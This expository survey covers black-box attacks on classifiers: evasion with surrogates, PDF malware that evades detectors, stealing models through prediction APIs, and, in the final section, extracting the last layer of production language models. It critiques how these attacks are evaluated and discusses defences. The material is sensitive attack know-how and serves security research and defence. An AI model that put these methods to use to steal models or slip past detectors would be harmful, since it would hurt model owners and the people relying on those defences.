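Sethi and Kantardzic use three measures of diversity, calculated only on the inputs that passed. The standard deviation shows how far the inputs spread around their average, but it doesn't show local crowding. The nearest-neighbour distance does, by averaging the distance from each input to its five closest neighbours. It doesn't show whether tight clusters are close together or far apart, so the third measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. This measure is the average length of the tree's links.

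For example, four points on a line at 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1 are each 0.1 from their closest neighbour. If the second pair moved to 0.3 and 0.4, those distances would stay the same, but the average link length of the spanning tree would fall from 0.37 to 0.13.

### Results against a linear defender

Three of the ten data sets come from security: Spambase (emails), KDD99 (network connections) and CAPTCHA (mouse movements of people and bots). The other seven are standard machine-learning test sets, in which "malicious" is only a label for one of the two classes. For instance, Digits08 contains handwritten zeros and eights, and an attack succeeds when the classifier classifies a made-up point as a zero.

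The defender in the main experiment was a linear SVM. All figures are percentages, and the attack rates are averages over 30 runs.

| Data set | Features | Defender's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Anchor Points attack rate | Reverse Engineering attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits08 | 16 | 98 | 92 | 96 | 93 |
| Credit | 61 | 79 | 71 | 98 | 80 |
| Cancer | 10 | 97 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| Qsar | 41 | 87 | 42 | 100 | 99 |
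| Sonar | 60 | 88 | 61 | 99 | 98 |
| Theorem | 51 | 72 | 57 | 97 | 87 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 78 | 71 | 98 | 95 |
| Spambase | 57 | 91 | 59 | 93 | 71 |
| KDD99 | 41 | 99 | 55 | 99 | 93 |
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 100 | 91 | 99 | 97 |

Anchor Points averaged 97.7% and Reverse Engineering 91.2%. Reverse Engineering produced more diverse attacks on every data set. On KDD99, for example, its average nearest-neighbour distance was 1.71, compared with 1.06 for Anchor Points.

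The KDD99 surrogate classified only 55% of the real connections correctly, but 93% of the attack inputs built with it evaded detection. Sethi and Kantardzic take this as evidence that a rough copy is enough for evasion. The surrogate had learned from artificial points rather than real connections, and, as with Vorobeychik and Li's copies, accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to accuracy on an attacker's inputs.

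Reverse Engineering did worst on Spambase, Credit and Theorem. A shortage of probes is a more likely cause than the shape of the data. When Sethi and Kantardzic raised the probe budget on these three data sets, the attack rate rose, most of all on Spambase, and then levelled off at about 85% near 1,500 probes. They attribute the poor results on Credit and Theorem to data that a straight boundary separates badly. That doesn't explain much, because the surrogate had to copy the defender's boundary, which was straight however badly it fitted the data.

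For Spambase, they point to the heavy-tailed distributions of most features, where nearly all real emails have values close to zero and a few have values far above. A search that draws values evenly between 0 and 1 therefore puts most of its probes where there is hardly any real mail.

### Trees, forests and a commercial service

Sethi and Kantardzic repeated the experiment against four non-linear defenders, still using a linear surrogate. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the majority label of the three most similar training examples. The radial SVM can produce curved boundaries. The decision tree applies a series of tests to single features, such as whether the third one is above 0.2, and the random forest combines the votes of 50 trees. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each data set.

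| Defender | Anchor Points: average | Anchor Points: worst | Reverse Engineering: average | Reverse Engineering: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 97% | 89% (Digits08) | 93% | 78% (Credit) |
| Radial SVM | 93% | 48% (Spambase) | 86% | 50% (Theorem) |
| Decision tree | 83% | 8% (Spambase) | 62% | 11% (Spambase) |
| Random forest | 90% | 62% (Theorem) | 73% | 27% (KDD99) |

Reverse Engineering's attack rate fell more because a linear surrogate can't represent the box-shaped regions that trees and forests accept. On KDD99 with a random forest, Reverse Engineering's rate fell to 27%, while Anchor Points, which doesn't use a surrogate, still reached 92%.

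Both methods failed on Spambase with a decision tree. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, this tree relied on a few key features, while the attacks spread their changes over all 57 features regardless of importance. The heavy tails probably made this worse, since they push the tree's thresholds close to zero and leave narrow bands of acceptable values. If a tree accepts a message only when one particular feature lies within a band 0.04 wide, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 will move a point out of the middle of that band about five times in six. With two such features, only about one noisy point in 40 stays acceptable. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest smaller noise and partial reverse engineering as a remedy, but don't report testing it on the tree.

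In *'Security Theater'*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) wonder whether the low rates against decision trees indicate real resistance to attack. The other data sets give little support for this, since Anchor Points got between 79% and 97% of its inputs past the trees trained on them. A forest trained on Spambase also accepted 99% of the Anchor Points inputs and 98% of the Reverse Engineering ones, although the tree trained on the same emails was almost impossible to attack this way.

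Sethi and Kantardzic also attacked a remote service, the Google Cloud Prediction API. Customers uploaded data, Google trained a model of an undisclosed type on it, and customers could then query the model. On Spambase and KDD99, every attack input from both methods passed, and on CAPTCHA the two methods' rates were 99% and 97%. The 1,000 probes cost about 50 cents. The Spambase surrogate classified only 48.1% of real emails correctly, about the same as chance, but every attack input built with it passed.

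The service was a true black box, but the researchers had supplied its training data and could submit any list of feature values, which a sender of real emails can't do.

### The blacklist test

To test whether diversity helps an attacker, Sethi and Kantardzic simulated a defender who eventually identifies all 2,000 attack inputs and adds them to a blacklist. The defender then blocks any new input within a distance of $0.1\sqrt{d}$ of a blacklisted one, where $d$ is the number of features. The attacker, unaware of the blacklist, makes another 2,000 inputs from what they had already learned.

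The blacklist stopped 45% of the new Anchor Points attacks on average. It stopped no Reverse Engineering attacks on eight of the ten data sets. Extending its reach would have blocked more attacks, but also more legitimate inputs.

Much of this advantage comes from the number of features. On Spambase, which has 57 features, the blacklist blocks inputs within 0.76 of a stored point. Two random points in a space of that size are about 3.1 apart on average, so a blacklist of 2,000 points would hardly ever stop random inputs either. The test shows that Anchor Points attacks cluster enough for approximate matching to catch many of them, but not that Reverse Engineering defeats the blacklist because its probes are carefully chosen.

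### How many random points would have passed?

A classifier must label every point in the input space, including the large regions where it had no training examples. If it labels most of that space legitimate, an attacker can succeed without learning anything about it.

In a later paper from the same group, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) imagine training data with one legitimate example, whose $N$ yes-or-no features are all 1, and one malicious example, whose features are all 0. A classifier that checks a single feature gets both right and accepts half of all possible inputs. One that requires every feature to be 1 also gets both right, but accepts only one input in $2^N$. One that requires at least one feature to be 1 gets both right too, but accepts every input except one. With ten features, a random probe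 therefore has a 50%, 0.1% or 99.9% chance of evasion, depending on which of the three classifiers the defender chose.

Sethi and Kantardzic report no attack rate for random points on the ten data sets, but their seed phase allows a rough estimate. They give the average number of random probes it took to find the seeds. If the search continued until it had one accepted and one rejected point, as Reverse Engineering requires, and the classifier accepts a share $p$ of the space, the expected number is

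$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

This is smallest, at 3, when the classifier accepts exactly half the space. The lowest reported average is 2.93, which fits. The formula gives the same answer for $p$ and $1-p$, so we can't tell from the count alone which class is larger. On most data sets, the exploration results make this clear. On Qsar, for instance, the classifier accepted 99% of the Anchor Points probes even though the noise had grown to almost half the range of each feature.

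| Data set | Random probes needed for seeds | Share of space accepted (estimate) | Anchor Points attack rate | Reverse Engineering attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qsar | 49.5 | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Cancer | 42.9 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Sonar | 24.0 | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| CAPTCHA | 7.3 | 86% | 99% | 97% |
| KDD99 | 6.1 | 83% | 99% | 93% |
| Diabetes | 2.9 | 50% | 98% | 95% |
| Spambase | 20.6 | 5% | 93% | 71% |

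For Digits08, Credit and Theorem the evidence doesn't settle which class is larger, and the estimates lie anywhere between about 25% and 75%.

On Qsar, Cancer and Sonar, random points would have done almost as well as either method. The KDD99 result is also less impressive than it looks, because about 83% of random points would probably have passed without any surrogate. But on Spambase, Anchor Points raised the attack rate from about 5% to 93%, and Diabetes also shows a clear gain. The methods do learn from their probes, but the averages of 97.7% and 91.2% greatly overstate how much of the success is due to learning.

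The diversity figures fit this reading. The standard deviation of the Reverse Engineering inputs, apparently averaged over the features, was about 0.26 or 0.27 on every data set, close to the 0.29 expected for points spread evenly over the whole space.

Sethi and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion in the 2018 paper, writing that how easy an indiscriminate attack is depends on how much space the defender labels legitimate. They test this with a one-class classifier, which learns only from legitimate examples and draws a tight boundary around them. On artificial data with ten features, the Anchor Points attack rate was 4% against the one-class defender and 99% against an ordinary two-class one. The difference was much smaller on CAPTCHA, with 88% against the one-class defender and 99% against the two-class one. One-class models were too inaccurate on the group's other data sets to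 be worth testing.

No later study seems to have rerun the two methods with a random baseline or against current models. Other work in this field also tends to rely on a single success rate. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a survey of work on image classifiers, found that evaluations typically report success rates and the number of queries used but ignore how success varies between examples and tasks.

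### From feature lists to working files

The attack inputs in these experiments are lists of numbers. Nelson and colleagues had already warned that turning a chosen list of feature values into a real email is difficult, and here a matching email may not exist. The noise can give a fractional value to a feature that can only be present or absent, because neither algorithm rounds the result. It also changes each feature independently, although the features of a real message or connection constrain one another.

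Another flaw in the effective attack rate is that it counts every accepted point as a successful attack, even if the point would do no harm. By this measure, a spammer who sent 2,000 different harmless emails would have a nearly perfect attack rate. Lowd and Meek's cost function avoids this problem.

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, had already run an experiment that meets both objections. They altered real malicious PDF files and counted a success only if the altered file still behaved maliciously. They attacked two malware detectors, Hidost and an open-source reimplementation of PDFrate. PDFrate is a random forest that classifies a file by its metadata and the number, size and position of its parts. Hidost is a radial SVM that classifies a file by which of 6,087 structural elements it contains.

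Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious files from a public archive and kept 500 that both detectors caught and whose malicious behaviour they could reproduce. They excluded most of the others for doing nothing observable in the test environment. For each of the 500, a program generated a population of altered versions and opened each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a PDF reader. The program discarded any version that no longer made the same network requests as the original. It ranked the rest by the detector's score and used the most promising to start the next round.

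For each of the 500 originals, the search found a working file that evaded PDFrate and one that evaded Hidost. It ran on one ordinary desktop computer and took just under six days for PDFrate (16 minutes per file) and about two days for Hidost (5 minutes per file). The sandbox could test about 1,000 files an hour, which implies fewer than 300 tests per original on average. Early files took longer because the program kept successful sequences of changes and tried them on later files.

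According to Xu and colleagues, both detectors had learned incidental differences between the malicious and harmless files in their training data. An attacker could change these traits without affecting what the file did. The features also explain why the attacks transferred unevenly. Files made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, but files made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two.

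The Hidost result also shows that experiments on feature lists can make a detector look more secure than it is. Hidost's designers had tested it against what they considered the strongest conceivable imitation attack, and the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. They assumed that an attacker could only add features, and their test never produced an actual file. Attackers modifying real files had more freedom than that, but even so, 761 of the 2,859 evasive files found against Hidost used only additions.

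Xu and colleagues let their attacker see the detector's score, an important advantage over Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker. They thought that hiding the score might make their method infeasible, but *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports success without it. Its method, EvadeHC, constructs its own measure of progress, and it also evaded both detectors on all the test files. It outperformed earlier methods that used scores. In both studies, the attacker could check that each file still worked.

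An attacker who only submits inputs and sees the answers can evade accurate classifiers, even when those inputs have to be working malware. The PDF results don't confirm the percentages for emails or network connections. Confirming those would take an equivalent experiment, in which a program sends real messages or opens real connections and checks that they still serve the attacker's purpose.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Hardening Classifiers against Evasion*, asked whether feature lists are still good enough for building defences. They retrained PDF detectors on simulated attacks, then attacked the detectors with Xu and colleagues' program. Two Hidost-type detectors trained on altered feature lists remained vulnerable to the real files. Detectors trained on real evasive files resisted new ones after ten rounds.

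The feature lists became useful once Tong and colleagues identified "conserved" features, which hardly ever change in files that still work, and stopped the simulated attacker from changing them. Retraining on these constrained lists was nearly as effective as retraining on real files. The resulting detectors also held up better against a different attack, which defeated the detectors trained on real files. This suggests that letting the attacker change every feature is a bigger problem for feature-space attacks than the abstraction itself.

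### Defences that let the attacker in

Sethi and colleagues came to an unusual view of defence through their 2018 paper. A tight boundary around the legitimate data makes evasion harder, but an attacker who does get through has found inputs that look just like legitimate ones. Suppose the legitimate training example is (1, 1), the malicious one is (0, 0), and the classifier accepts anything with at least one 1. If the attacker uses (1, 0), the defender can retrain the classifier to require the second feature, but no retraining on these two features will help against an attacker who uses (1, 1). Sethi and colleagues therefore want the defender to keep the attacker unsure which features matter, so that attacks remain detectable.

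They measured this by training 50 linear classifiers, each on a random half of the features, and counting how many of the evading inputs split the vote, meaning that no label got more than 75% of it. Inputs like these look legitimate in some respects but not in others, so a defender can spot them. On a phishing data set, 62% of the evading inputs from ordinary Anchor Points attacks split the vote. The attacker could reduce this to 19% by training a similar group of classifiers on their own probes and keeping only the probes on which that group largely agreed. On the CAPTCHA data set, the share fell from 19% to 0.2%.

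Randomizing the defender's answers gave little lasting protection. Sethi and colleagues had the defender accept each input with a probability equal to its confidence that the input was legitimate, which lowered the Anchor Points attack rate by 22.9% on average. The attacker recovered most of that loss by sending each exploratory probe five times and trusting only the points that passed every time, a version of the tactic Lowd and Meek had predicted.

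They instead propose leaving half of the informative features out of the deployed classifier. Probing can't reveal that these features matter, because they don't affect the classifier's answers. The attacks therefore still look wrong on those features, which the defender can monitor separately. Against the more careful version of Anchor Points, this defence raised the share of attacks that split the vote from 19% to 56% on the phishing data, but only from 0.2% to 7.5% on CAPTCHA.

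Hiding features did not reduce evasion, and the attack rate stayed at 99%. It also made the classifier less accurate on three of the five data sets, by up to 4.6 percentage points. Hiding features helps only if the defender notices the attack and retrains in time. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) addresses this with Predict-Detect, a system designed to signal adversarial activity in a stream of inputs when few of them have labels.

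## Copying a model through its prediction service

Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker trained a linear surrogate only to choose attack inputs, and it worked for that purpose even when it was often wrong about real data. Other attackers want a copy accurate enough to replace the original. If a company charges for each prediction, a customer who copies the model can stop paying. A good copy can also reveal something about the training data, and an evader can study it without sending more probes to the original.

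Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, made such copies of models on two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML. Both worked like the Google service that Sethi and Kantardzic attacked. Of the two, only BigML let a model's owner charge other users. The researchers attacked only models they had trained themselves as stand-ins for a victim's.

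| Service | Type of model | Data set | Queries | Time | Price of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (incomes) | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the owner |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | Set by the owner |

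Each copy gave the same label as the original on every input the researchers tried. The inputs were both real data held back from training and random points from the whole feature space, so the match extended beyond ordinary inputs. These attacks relied on the scores that the services returned with each label, and Amazon gave its scores to 16 significant digits.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, the model behind Amazon's classifiers, turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability:

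$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant called the bias. An attacker who sees $p$ can undo the transformation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

Every answer therefore gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with $d$ features has $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ queries are enough, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

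Suppose a model has two features, and the attacker sends it three inputs.

| Input | Score $p$ | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

The bias is 0.5 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can now calculate the model's score for any input, such as 0.818 for (1, 1), without querying it again. The same method, without the logarithm, could reveal all the numbers in a 20-word spam filter using 21 messages.

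On their two-class data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than 10 cents on Google's service. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of records takes no more queries to copy than one with the same number of features trained on a few hundred.

With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker instead trains the copy, adjusting its weights until its scores match those the service returned. Tramèr and colleagues used 530 queries to copy a five-class logistic model with 530 unknowns this way. A neural network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy. A copy made with 2,225 queries agreed with it on 98.7% of the test data, and one made with 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%.

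Amazon's service complicated the attack by transforming the inputs before applying the model. By default, it divided the range of each numerical feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight. The attacker could find the edges of the bins by varying one feature and noting where the score jumped. The service also accepted incomplete inputs and treated missing features as zeros, so the attacker could isolate a feature's weight by sending a query with only that feature.

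The copy can also reduce the number of queries that another attack needs. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces from a model trained to identify 40 people, by searching for the image that the model most confidently assigned to each person. An attacker without access to the model's weights needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face this way, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy, with results that looked the same as those from the original.

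### Finding the paths through a decision tree

Equation-solving doesn't work on decision trees, because small changes to an input usually leave the score unchanged. Each path through a tree's tests ends at a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score. The score depends on the training examples in that leaf, so different leaves often have different scores, which the attacker can use to tell which leaf an input reached.

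Tramèr and colleagues illustrate their path-finding attack with a tree that has two features, size (from 0 to 100) and colour. The attacker first submits a red item of size 50 and notes the score. Changing the size to 0 or 100 gives other scores, so the tree must test size on this path. By repeatedly halving the interval, the attacker finds that the score changes at 40 and at 60. The attacker then tries the other colours, and only red gives the original score. This leaf therefore holds red items with sizes above 40 and up to 60. Each new score found during the search comes from another leaf, which the attacker explores in the same way until none are left.

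The attack can miss a test if the leaves on both sides of it have the same score. One of BigML's public trees, trained on a survey about steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The basic attack produced a copy that agreed with this tree on 92% of the test data and 86% of random points.

A second version of the attack used incomplete inputs. When a feature was missing, BigML's trees stopped at the first test that needed it and returned the score for that point in the tree. An empty query stopped at the first test in the tree. By filling in one feature at a time, the attacker could find out which feature that test used, then work down the tree layer by layer. This version copied the steak tree perfectly, as far as the researchers could tell. For the largest tree they tried, which had 318 leaves, it needed 29,609 queries instead of 101,057.

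### Rounding or withholding the scores

An obvious defence is to give less precise scores. In the two-feature example, rounding to two decimal places turns the scores into 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The attacker calculates a bias of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98. All three numbers have shrunk by about the same proportion, so the decision boundary has hardly moved. Rounding causes larger errors when scores are near 0 or 1. A score of 0.998 becomes 1.00, which makes the logarithm infinite.

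In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on attacks against multi-class logistic models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Rounding protected most classification trees better, because it gave more of their leaves the same score. For these trees, rounding to three or four places severely undermined the attack.

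Copying a model takes many more queries if the service withholds the scores. The attacker can still send random inputs, train a copy on the labels, and then query the points about which the copy is least certain. Tramèr and colleagues call this adaptive retraining. It worked well on the logistic models, but on neural networks it was hardly better than choosing every query at random.

| Target | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only | Agreement on test data with labels only |
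|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 827 | Over 99% |
| Multi-class logistic regression | 260 | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Lowd and Meek's line searches also worked on the two-class models but needed about 2,050 queries on average. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying the neural networks would save an attacker any money compared with paying for predictions as an ordinary customer.

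### A surrogate for misleading the target

An attacker who only wants to evade a neural network can do so with far fewer queries. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a network that they could query only for labels. They trained a surrogate on those labels, altered images until the surrogate misclassified them, and sent the altered images to the target. This relies on transfer, the tendency of inputs crafted against one model to fool another.

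Their first target was a network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the service trained a classifier that was about 95% accurate, without disclosing its design. They began the attack with 100 digits that one of them had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

A hundred examples are too few to train a useful surrogate, and random noise made such poor queries that the surrogate learned nothing from them. Papernot and colleagues instead used the surrogate itself to generate new queries:

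$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x F_y(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is an image the attacker has already submitted, $y$ is the label the target gave it, and $F_y$ is the surrogate's score for that label. The gradient $\nabla_x F_y(x)$ measures how the score changes with each pixel, and $\text{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1. For example, an image might have two pixels, with brightness 0.5 and 0.3. If the score for $y$ rises as the first pixel gets brighter and falls as the second does, a step of $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the new query (0.6, 0.2). The attacker wants to query the target where its output is likely to be changing, because those answers are the most informative about its decision boundary.

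The attacker labels the new images by querying the target, adds them to the training set, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Each round doubles the training set, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400. The surrogate was then only 67% accurate on real digits. Another surrogate that started from 150 standard test images reached 81%.

Papernot and colleagues crafted the attack images mainly with the fast gradient sign method. It changes every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the surrogate's error. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, MetaMind's network misclassified 79% of the images crafted with the first surrogate and 84% of those crafted with the second.

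They then attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. Amazon returned scores, but the researchers ignored them. The table shows the percentage of altered images that each service misclassified, again with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
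|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4 | 96.2 | 84.5 | 88.9 |
| 2,000 (refined method) | 95.7 | 95.8 | 91.6 | 97.7 |
| 6,400 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 97.2 | 92.1 |

The refined method saves queries by generating new images from a random selection of the old ones instead of all of them. It also reverses the direction of the step every few rounds, which keeps pixel values from drifting to the limits of their range.

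These rates include mistakes the classifiers would have made anyway. Amazon's and Google's models misread about 8% of unaltered digits. The alterations are also large, nearly a third of the black-to-white range for each pixel, although Papernot and colleagues judged that people could still read the digits.

### Why an inaccurate surrogate can work

To evade the target, the attacker needs to know which changes will push an input towards the boundary. A surrogate can reveal these changes even if its boundary is in the wrong place. Suppose the target accepts an input when $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ is positive, while the surrogate accepts it when $x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.8$ is positive. If both features run from 0 to 1, the two models disagree on about half of all possible inputs. But in both models, lowering $x_1$ and raising $x_2$ moves an accepted input towards rejection.

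| Input | Target's score | Surrogate's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3), the original | 1.0 | 0.3 | Both accept |
| (0.2, 0.5), changed by 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | Only the surrogate changes its label |
| (0, 0.7), changed by 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.3 | Both change their label |

The first change is big enough to fool the surrogate but not the target, so the attack doesn't transfer. The bigger change in the same direction fools the target too.

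Papernot and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in their digit classifiers. They compared the directions in which attacks computed from the surrogate and from a target trained on their own machine would change each pixel. Near the centre of the image, where the digit is, the directions matched more often than by chance. Surrogates that matched the target less often also produced attacks that transferred less well.

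The size of the change, $\varepsilon$, also mattered. About 85% of the images transferred to that target with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but only 22% with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy does not correlate strongly with how well its attacks transfer. They based this on three surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier, where attacks from one that was 60% accurate transferred at least as well as attacks from two that were 71% accurate. However, their published figures for nine surrogates for a digit classifier give a correlation of about 0.88 between accuracy and transfer. The three surrogates without convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in an image) had the lowest values on both measures. An attacker can therefore succeed with an inaccurate surrogate, but a more accurate one will probably do better.

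Attacks rarely transferred to a target trained to withstand large changes. Papernot and colleagues tested adversarial training, which adds altered images with the correct labels to the training data. When they trained the target on changes of 0.3, 94% of the images they altered by that amount using the surrogate fooled the surrogate, but only 1.3% fooled the target.

Training on changes of 0.15 gave much less protection. Images with changes of 0.3 fooled the target 39% of the time when the attacker computed them on the surrogate, but only 10% when the attacker computed them on the target itself. The training had made the target's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its errors, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. The surrogate still had useful gradients. A defence that looks strong against an attacker with full access may therefore be weaker against one who can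 only send queries.

### Accuracy and fidelity

An attacker who wants to steal a model needs a copy with high accuracy, while one who wants to evade it needs a copy with high fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines accuracy as how often a copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity as how often it gives the same answer as the target. Suppose the target labels emails as spam or not spam, and gets 90 out of 100 right. A copy that repeats all its answers has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A copy that gets all 100 emails right has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 90%, because it disagrees with the target on the 10 emails the target got wrong.

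The more accurate copy is better for someone who wants free predictions, but someone planning a further attack needs to know the target's mistakes and is better off with the more faithful one. Fidelity also depends on which inputs one tests, as it did for the copies that Vorobeychik and Li studied.

The strictest realistic goal is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the target for every possible input. The two models may still have different weights. For example, many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output for any input.

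Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks are impractical to copy this exactly. They constructed two-layer networks of width $3k$ that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy, where $p$ is the number of values each feature can take. If the features are pixels with 256 brightness levels and the network has width 12, $p^k$ is more than four billion. Such a network can output zero everywhere except in one tiny region, which the attacker has to find. This is a worst case, and most networks trained for practical use are unlikely to look like this.

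Training a surrogate limits the fidelity an attacker can reach. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the original training data and settings but reached at most 93.4% fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues therefore developed a second attack that calculates the weights directly, as equation-solving does for logistic regression. It recovered functionally equivalent copies, but only of two-layer networks, and it needed scores in double precision (about 16 significant digits). Their surrogate training produced less exact copies but worked on much larger models, including an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images.

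### Working within a query limit

In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018), Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues attacked DatumBox, a service that labelled texts as subjective or objective and allowed free users 1,000 calls a day. They first used ten days' worth of calls to label 10,000 tweets. A neural network trained on half of these tweets gave different labels from DatumBox's on about 13% of the other half.

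They then tried to reduce the number of calls with active learning, in which the attacker queries only the examples that seem most informative. They trained a first surrogate on 100 labelled tweets and used it to score new ones. They sent DatumBox only the tweets that scored close to the surrogate's threshold, since it was most likely to misclassify those.

| Labelled tweets used for training | Disagreement on subjective / objective tweets: chosen queries | Disagreement on subjective / objective tweets: random queries |
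|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% / 31% | 34% / 31% |
| 324 | 28% / 27% | 31% / 31% |
| 679 | 24% / 23% | 30% / 31% |
| 1,107 | 19% / 19% | 31% / 31% |

The whole attack, including the 100 tweets set aside for testing, used 1,207 calls, which would take two days. The evidence is thin, however. The percentages match a test set of 74 subjective and 26 objective tweets, so the improvement on objective tweets came from three tweets. Shi and colleagues also tuned the surrogate's settings on the test data, which probably inflated the measured agreement.

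An evader with a limited number of queries must also decide whether to use each one to train the surrogate or to attack. *AMEBA* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese, 2021) treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find out which slot machine pays best while playing them. Here the two machines are training and attacking.

AMEBA counts the successes and failures of each action. An attack succeeds if the target misclassifies the input, and a training query succeeds if it makes the surrogate better at predicting the target's labels. Before each query, AMEBA draws a random estimate of each action's success rate, based on the counts so far, and takes the action with the higher estimate. The estimates vary widely at first, so AMEBA tries both actions. As the counts grow, it increasingly takes the action that has worked better.

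Calzavara and colleagues compared AMEBA with attackers who used a fixed number of queries to train a surrogate and the rest to attack. All of them, including AMEBA, had 1,000 queries and a linear surrogate. The fixed attackers used between 100 and 800 queries for training. The table gives the best result among them, although a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which split was best.

| Data set | Target | Successful attacks by AMEBA | Successful attacks with the best fixed split |
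|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Random forest | 395 | 245 |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 326 | 186 |
| CodRNA | Random forest | 411 | 290 |
| Wine Quality | Random forest | 241 | 230 |

These figures are for the smaller of the two changes tested on each data set. With the larger change, AMEBA's lead over the best fixed split fell from 61% to 21% for a random forest on Spambase.

The comparison probably favours AMEBA. It attacked by altering examples from a pool of 900 and took its training queries from a separate pool. The fixed attackers had to take their extra training examples from the 900, which left them with fewer to attack. Some of AMEBA's lead may therefore come from having more examples. The attacks also changed lists of feature values, so the Spambase results have the same weakness as Sethi and Kantardzic's, which is that there may be no actual email that matches the altered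 values.

### Extraction from language models

Most of these early experiments targeted small classifiers. Today's commercial language models are far too large to copy by solving for every weight, but outsiders have recovered parts of some of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

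A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. The layers before the last one summarise the text so far as a list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary. The length of this list is called the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies the list by a matrix to get a score for every item in the vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary in no more independent ways than there are numbers in the short list, however many texts the attacker submits.

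In the simplest case, the hidden dimension is 1, the vocabulary has three words and the last layer's weights are (2, −1, 3). Every answer is then a multiple of those weights, such as (4, −2, 6) or (1, −0.5, 1.5). An attacker who sees that all the answers lie on one line can conclude that the hidden dimension is 1. The direction of the line gives the weights up to a common factor, which the attacker cannot determine from the answers. For larger models, the attacker uses singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the number of independent directions in a set of data. This recovers the weights up to a linear change of coordinates.

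Carlini and colleagues found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The last layer alone can't generate text, however. According to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), nobody has extended the attack to a second layer because the scores limit what can be learned about deeper layers, not because researchers have overlooked a technique.

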